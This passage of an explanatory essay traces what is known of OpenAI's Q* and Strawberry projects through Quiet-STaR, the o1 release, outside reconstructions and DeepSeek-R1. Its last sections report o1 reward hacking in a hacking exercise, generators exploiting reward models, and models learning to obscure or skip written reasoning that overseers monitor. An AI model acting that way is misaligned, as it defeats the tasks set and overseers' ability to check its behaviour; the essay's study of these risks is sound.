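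1. After every token in a passage, the model generates several short hidden thoughts. Two special tokens mark the start and end of each thought. The researchers initially gave these the same internal representation as a dash, since writers often use a dash for a pause.
2. The model predicts the following text both with and without the thought. A small additional network, the mixing head, decides how much weight each prediction gets. This matters early in training, when the thoughts are unfamiliar to the model and would otherwise make its predictions worse.
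3. The training procedure makes a thought more likely if it helped to predict the text that really followed.

Generating the thoughts one position at a time would take far too long. The researchers arranged the computation so that each thought depends only on the text before it and its own earlier tokens, not on other thoughts. A single pass through the model can then add one token to each thought.

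The reward for a thought T is

r = log p(X | T) − log p̄(X)

where X is the next few tokens of the real text, p(X | T) is the probability that the model gives them after the thought, and p̄(X) is the average of this probability over all the thoughts generated at the same position. A thought earns a positive reward by beating that average. The model's parameters then move in the direction

r · ∇ log p(T | preceding text)

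This is REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method. The gradient has the same form as in the original STaR paper, except that the reward varies by degree instead of being either 1 or 0. The researchers found training more stable when they ignored negative rewards, so the model learned only from its successes, as in STaR. They based the reward on several tokens of the following text because a useful thought may help with the general sense of a passage without helping with the next word.

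Zelikman and colleagues applied the method to Mistral 7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on web pages with a lot of mathematics. With no training on the test questions, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, and longer thoughts gave better results. The GSM8K scores are low because the model had to answer directly. When it also wrote out a chain of thought and took the majority answer of eight attempts, the hidden thoughts raised its accuracy from 40.6% to 47.7%, although on a sample of only 128 problems. Training on more general web pages helped less, raising GSM8K accuracy only to 8.1%.

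On average, the thoughts barely improved the model's prediction of a token, and the benefit was concentrated on difficult tokens. In a passage about magnesium nitride, a thought that began to write out the reaction of magnesium with nitrogen helped the model predict that the compound is made by heating the metal. But this version could not limit its thoughts to difficult tokens. With thoughts of 16 tokens, the length used in one run, the model had to generate at least 16 extra tokens for every token of text. In several runs, accuracy on the test questions also eventually began to fall.

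None of this is evidence about OpenAI. *Quiet-STaR* came from Stanford and a company called Notbad AI, and it appeared at least eight months after the breakthrough that The Information described. It fed the rumour mainly through its name. On the paper's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, one reader commented only "Q* ?". On OpenAI's developer forum, one user asked whether this was the Q* from the time of Altman's firing. Another dismissed the idea, noting that the work came from Stanford, and one of the paper's authors explained the method there without mentioning Q*. The Decoder's *Quiet-STaR trains AI to think before it speaks* pointed out that Quiet-STaR could be shortened to "Q*", and that both presumably gave better results with more time to think. The same article stated as fact that Q* aimed to combine language models with planning algorithms, though this had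 been a guess four months earlier and no new information had come out to confirm it.

### The Strawberry report

In July 2024, Reuters reported in *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'* that Strawberry was the new name of the Q* project. A source with knowledge of the matter saw "similarities" between it and STaR, the first support for the STaR guess from anyone who claimed to know the project. A source also told Reuters that Strawberry involved a specialized kind of post-training, the stage at which developers adapt a model that has already learned from a huge body of text.

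Earlier in the year, two other people had seen demonstrations of what OpenAI staff told them was Q*. It answered science and mathematics questions that were too hard for the models then on the market. A fuller version of the story, Reuters' *OpenAI develops new reasoning tech under 'Strawberry' project* (2024), adds that OpenAI had tested a model that scored over 90% on MATH, though Reuters could not determine whether this was Strawberry.

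"Similarities" could describe a close or a loose resemblance, since any method that trains a model on its own successful reasoning resembles STaR. That includes Lambert's proposal, which uses a PRM to determine what counts as success. The source may not have known the details either, since Reuters was told that the workings of Strawberry were a closely kept secret even within OpenAI. The remark about post-training is more informative because it counts against the simplest form of the AI Explained hypothesis, in which OpenAI leaves the generator unchanged and uses more compute for sampling and checking. The story does not mention process supervision or tree search, but it contains so little about technique that the omission is only weak evidence that Strawberry didn't use them.

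Reuters had also seen an internal document that described OpenAI's goals for Strawberry but not how it worked. The company hoped for models that could plan ahead, browse the web on their own and carry out "deep research" over an extended period. It was training and testing them on a special dataset, but Reuters could not find out what it contained. OpenAI's spokesperson did not directly address questions about the project.

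Noah Goodman, a Stanford professor who co-wrote both the STaR and Quiet-STaR papers, told Reuters that STaR could in theory take language models beyond human-level intelligence, which he found "both exciting and terrifying". He was speaking about his own method. He had no affiliation with OpenAI and was not familiar with Strawberry, which makes it less likely that Q* was his group's Quiet-STaR under another name. Some people still concluded that it was, and traders in a small play-money prediction market, *Is the Q-star misterious technique claimed by openAI the same as Quiet-STaR*, put the chance at 78%. The market's page quoted the story's passage about STaR, but the method Reuters's source had named was the original STaR from 2022.

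## What o1 and OpenAI's later statements revealed

OpenAI previewed the Strawberry model on 12 September 2024 under the name o1. OpenAI researchers Noam Brown and Hunter Lightman discussed the project soon afterwards in a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. As far as Lightman knew, the name Strawberry came from a box of strawberries someone was eating when the team needed a code name. The link between Strawberry and Q* still depends on Reuters. When a host remarked that Strawberry was "more relatable than Q-Star", Brown went on to another subject. OpenAI's statements about o1 are therefore evidence about Q* only if Reuters was right, and even then the method may have changed in the ten months between the first reports and the release.

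### Training, scores and staff

OpenAI described o1's training very briefly in its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The company used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought well, and the training needed little data. Through this training, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and change its approach when stuck. OpenAI did not disclose what earned a reward, which is the point on which STaR and process supervision differ.

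Two graphs in the announcement show o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-problem exam for the strongest high-school math students in the United States. Accuracy rises steadily with training compute in one and with test-time compute in the other. Both plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain requires multiplying the compute. Both measure accuracy with a single attempt at each problem. OpenAI's work of 2021 and 2023 used extra test-time compute to generate more solutions to choose from, whereas o1 apparently used it to reason longer within one solution.

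OpenAI reported the AIME scores in three ways:

| Model | One attempt | Majority answer of 64 attempts | Top-ranked of 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | not reported |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 93% |

On MATH, o1 solved 94.8% of the problems in one attempt. In 2023 GPT-4 reached 78.2% using 1,860 attempts per problem and a PRM. Some of the improvement must come from a better starting model, but GPT-4o scored only 60.3%, so the new training probably accounts for most of it. The score is also consistent with the Reuters story of July 2024, which described an unnamed model that had scored over 90% on the same benchmark.

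The 93% on AIME looks like the best evidence for a PRM. OpenAI got it by having a "learned scoring function" rank 1,000 solutions to each problem, much as in the best-of-N test of *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The company used such a function again at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, where a version of o1 with extra training in programming could submit 50 programs per problem. Choosing the programs with the scoring function and two kinds of test cases earned 213 points, while choosing at random would have averaged 156.

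A learned scoring function is a reward model, so OpenAI was still using verifiers in 2024. But the phrase could describe an ORM as well as a PRM. OpenAI also mentioned the function only for choosing among finished answers, which is no evidence of how it trained o1. The ten-point lead over the majority vote may be partly due to the larger number of samples, since the function chose from 1,000 solutions and the vote used 64.

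The list of contributors that OpenAI published with o1 gives the process supervision guess some support. Four of the ten people who wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Ilya Sutskever and Karl Cobbe) are among its 21 "foundational contributors", and a fifth, Bowen Baker, appears further down. Łukasz Kaiser, whose involvement had impressed the presenter of the AI Explained video, was one of the project's leaders. However, Francis Song, another foundational contributor, co-wrote the DeepMind paper that found little difference between process and outcome supervision, and people also bring their experience of what didn't work to a new project. None of the four people who wrote the STaR paper is on the list, but OpenAI could have used the published method without hiring them.

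### What the researchers added

Three o1 researchers explained the reasons for their approach on 3 October 2024, in a talk also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. Giambattista Parascandolo had joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on reasoning, and showed some of his slides from that time. On one slide, GPT-3 had to give the total weight of 29 bags of potatoes plus another 17, each weighing 7 kg. It answered 46 kg, giving the number of bags as the weight, but reached the correct 322 kg when the prompt told it to think first.

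Prompts of this sort were unreliable, and the models could not keep up the reasoning for long. Parascandolo said this was because the training text contains few examples of such reasoning, since "people don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere". A textbook proof, for example, leaves out the failed attempts. OpenAI instead used RL to have the model develop its own way of reasoning. Ahmed El-Kishky, another speaker, said that the resulting chains of thought were longer and better than prompted ones, and that the habit of going back to fix mistakes emerged during this training. When an audience member asked whether new training data could explain the improvement, Parascandolo replied that the same data would not have worked as well without the new algorithm.

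All this is compatible with STaR, in which a model also learns from reasoning it wrote itself, and with a PRM, which can score a model's reasoning as easily as a person's. It makes it less likely that OpenAI relied mainly on people to write the reasoning.

Lightman's account in the podcast is more helpful, because he was the first author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*. He said he had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and that his team had built "various different bespoke systems" for it. Later, a model trained with the new method scored higher than all of them. When he read its chains of thought, he saw it write that something was wrong and then try another approach, which he had not expected of a model that only predicts the next token. Lightman did not list the bespoke systems, but they presumably included the 2023 PRM. If so, o1's method differed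 from the published one, though it could still have included a PRM.

Brown said the researchers had discussed how to get a model to backtrack. They eventually tried letting it think for longer as a baseline, and the backtracking appeared almost by itself. He contrasted this with AlphaGo, which used its thinking time for Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible continuations by sampling them. He said that method worked well for Go but not for poker, while o1's way of thinking was general. This counts against the guess that Brown had come to OpenAI to build a tree search for language, although he avoided saying explicitly that o1 had none.

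The researchers disagree about how sudden the progress was. Lightman and Brown both described a moment that convinced them, while Parascandolo remembered a gradual improvement.

### Reconstructions from outside

The announcement set off a second round of guessing, this time with better clues. In the autumn of 2024, Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell and the AI company Hugging Face, and Daniel Ritter sorted the possibilities into four "suspects" in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*. They drew on published papers, conversations with experts and rumours. They assumed that the released o1 was a single language model writing one coherent chain of thought, and that its training signal came from problems with checkable answers.

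| Suspect | How training would work | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Sample many chains of thought and train on those that reach a right answer | Very simple, and has worked before | No evidence that it teaches a model to plan or to correct itself; wasteful |
| Process rewards | Use step scores to guide the sampling, then train on the successes | Guidance during reasoning is effective | May not be enough for planning; the scorer must somehow merge with the generator |
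| Search, as in AlphaZero | Search a tree of steps, then train both the generator and its guide on the results | The best-known success of RL | Complex and costly; OpenAI's comments point away from it |
| Learning to correct | Start from a failed attempt, find a correction and train on the whole sequence | Teaches correction, with one model at the end | Complicated training and little evidence so far |

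STaR belongs to the first group, and Lambert's 2023 hypothesis belongs roughly to the second, with some of the third. The fourth was not among the main guesses about Q*. It is attractive because it can turn a tree search into ordinary text. The training examples include a mistaken step, the recognition of the mistake and a better step, so the finished model backtracks as it writes and needs no separate search. Rush and Ritter noted that the training can fail if the model learns to ignore the bad first attempt.

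Their slides also cover a way round the expense of human step labels, which Lee had seen as an obstacle in 2023. Take a partial solution with steps z₁ to zₜ, have the model finish it N times, and check the final answers y₁ to y_N. The estimated value of the partial solution is

v(z₁, …, zₜ) ≈ (1/N) · Σₙ Ver(yₙ)

where Ver is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If six of eight continuations succeed, the value is 0.75, and if the next step reduces it to 0.1, that step was probably a mistake. A PRM can learn from these estimates. Its scores apply to steps but derive entirely from outcomes, so the two kinds of supervision are less distinct than the papers of 2022 and 2023 suggest.

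Lambert published his first reconstruction, Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, four days after the release. He thought Q* was the original method, a tree search that found valuable lines of reasoning, and Strawberry was a model trained with it. In training, a PRM would score each step and another signal would reward the right answer. If a solution went wrong at step 9, the system could regenerate it from there and learn from the difference between the two versions. When answering users, o1 would write several candidates for each step, rate them itself and continue from the best.

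Lambert's evidence for that last part was indirect. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview. The input price was the same as that of Anthropic's large model Claude 3 Opus, although Lambert thought o1 was no bigger than GPT-4o. Generating hidden candidates would explain the high price. The graph of test-time compute also suggested that OpenAI could adjust some setting, such as the number of candidates per step. Lambert knew that an OpenAI representative had called o1 a "model" and "not a system", but suspected that this description was incomplete.

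By December he was arguing the other side. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* sets out how OpenAI could have built o1 with large-scale RL and rewards for outcomes alone, without a search tree. OpenAI could have made the graph without a way to set how long the model reasoned. It could have put the same questions to the model many times, sorted the answers by the length of the reasoning, and plotted the accuracy of each group. The October talk offers some support for this. Asked how o1 decides how much to reason, a speaker said it was up to the model for now. But OpenAI's announcement mentions a "maximal test-time compute setting", so the company did have some control. That setting could just as well have limited the length of the reasoning as set the number of branches.

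Lambert also drew on his own work on Tülu 3, an openly available model. When his team ran its outcome-based RL for longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in a single chain of thought. The kind of self-checking that had looked like search in September could evidently arise without step scores. Lambert still saw a possible role for supervising the reasoning. He supposed that when a final answer was wrong, another language model might find the error and suggest a way to continue, and he allowed that OpenAI might have used process rewards to create its earliest training examples. *A Roadmap to o1 from Reinforcement Learning Perspective* (2024), from the same month, still included search as one of the four components of its reconstruction.

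### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested the simpler explanation by building such a model. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying RL to a language model without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The rewards came from two fixed rules, neither of which judged the reasoning steps. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, one rule checked math answers against the correct ones and ran programs on test cases from competitions, and the other rewarded the required format.

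The algorithm, called GRPO, is a close relative of the policy gradient in the STaR paper. The model writes a group of solutions to the same question, with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on. Solution i then has the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and training makes the solution more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are right and the reward is simply 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution has a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. STaR would train on the four successes and throw the other twelve away. GRPO learns from the failures as well, but like STaR without its hints, it learns nothing from a question that the model always gets wrong.

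R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied RL. Next it sampled many solutions, kept the good ones and fine-tuned on them, which is very nearly a round of STaR. A last stage of RL made the model more helpful and less harmful. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey that first appeared in 2024 and now covers later models, DeepSeek added learned reward models only in this last stage, to judge human preferences. R1 performed about as well on reasoning tasks as the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024.

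DeepSeek had also tried PRMs and Monte Carlo tree search, and reported that both failed. According to a reader's notes on the paper, the trouble with PRMs was that steps were difficult to define and label correctly, and that the generator learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Tree search was abandoned, according to the same notes, because the value model that guides it was hard to train. OpenAI's 2023 experiments could not have revealed that a generator would learn to exploit a PRM, because they kept the generator fixed.

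R1 shows that a model can match o1 without a PRM or tree search. This does not show that OpenAI did without them, since two companies can reach the same performance by different methods, and OpenAI may have solved problems with PRMs that DeepSeek did not. R1's result may also not be fully independent of OpenAI's work. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that their starting model's training data could have unintentionally included text written by OpenAI's models. If so, R1-Zero may have learned some of its reasoning habits from that text before RL began.

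### RLSlow and the unsupervised chain of thought

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the most direct later account from inside the company in September 2026. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the first results to convince him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, and so unlock pretrained models' ability "to form their own chains of thought", came in mid-2023 from a research project called "RLSlow". He and a colleague, Szymon, spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime.

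Pachocki does not mention Q*, so identifying it with RLSlow is an inference, though a reasonable one. The Information described a breakthrough made before July 2023 that other researchers then built on, and the alarm that the reports attributed to OpenAI's staff resembles Pachocki's own. But OpenAI was trying several approaches to reasoning, and Q* could have been another of them, or a name for only part of RLSlow. If the two were the same, then Q* already involved training models on reasoning they produced themselves, and was not just a better way to select finished solutions. In a public talk in July 2023, Lightman said that how to train a generator with step labels was still an open question. This suggests that RLSlow had succeeded by another route, although he was unlikely to announce an unpublished result in public.

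The essay also bears on process supervision, because Pachocki explains why OpenAI wants to avoid rewarding or punishing the chain of thought itself. Much of a reasoning model's ability depends on what it writes before answering. If training rewards only the outcome of that reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of what it writes, so people can read it for warning signs. If training also rewards or punishes the reasoning, the model may learn to write acceptable thoughts without changing how it acts.

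In 2023 OpenAI had argued nearly the opposite, that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning people approve of. That argument depends on approval improving the reasoning, while Pachocki worries that it only makes the reasoning look better. DeepMind's researchers had raised this possibility in 2022, when they warned that written reasoning need not match a model's internal computation. But leaving the reasoning unsupervised doesn't address the original worry, that a model rewarded for outcomes will get them by any means that works. OpenAI reported "interesting instances of reward hacking" in its safety tests of o1, and El-Kishky apparently described one in the October talk. In a hacking exercise, the program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 launched a new copy in a way that gave it the answer. Such behaviour would be harder to understand without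 a readable chain of thought.

How far the policy rules out a PRM depends on its wording. In the 2024 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought", and gave this and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the raw text from users. Marking an algebra step right or wrong involves neither compliance nor preferences, so this wording left room for a PRM. The same announcement also described teaching o1 OpenAI's safety rules and how to reason about them, which influenced the content of its reasoning at least somewhat. Pachocki gave a broader rule, which was to optimise the outcomes and not "supervise the process itself". Taken literally, this excludes rewarding individual steps, even for correctness. But he wrote only that OpenAI has "strived to maintain" the rule since o1-preview, not that it always kept to it. He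 did not say how RLSlow or o1-preview itself had been trained.

By 2026 the rule had become harder to follow. Pachocki reported that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. One reason is that the models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. The models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down.
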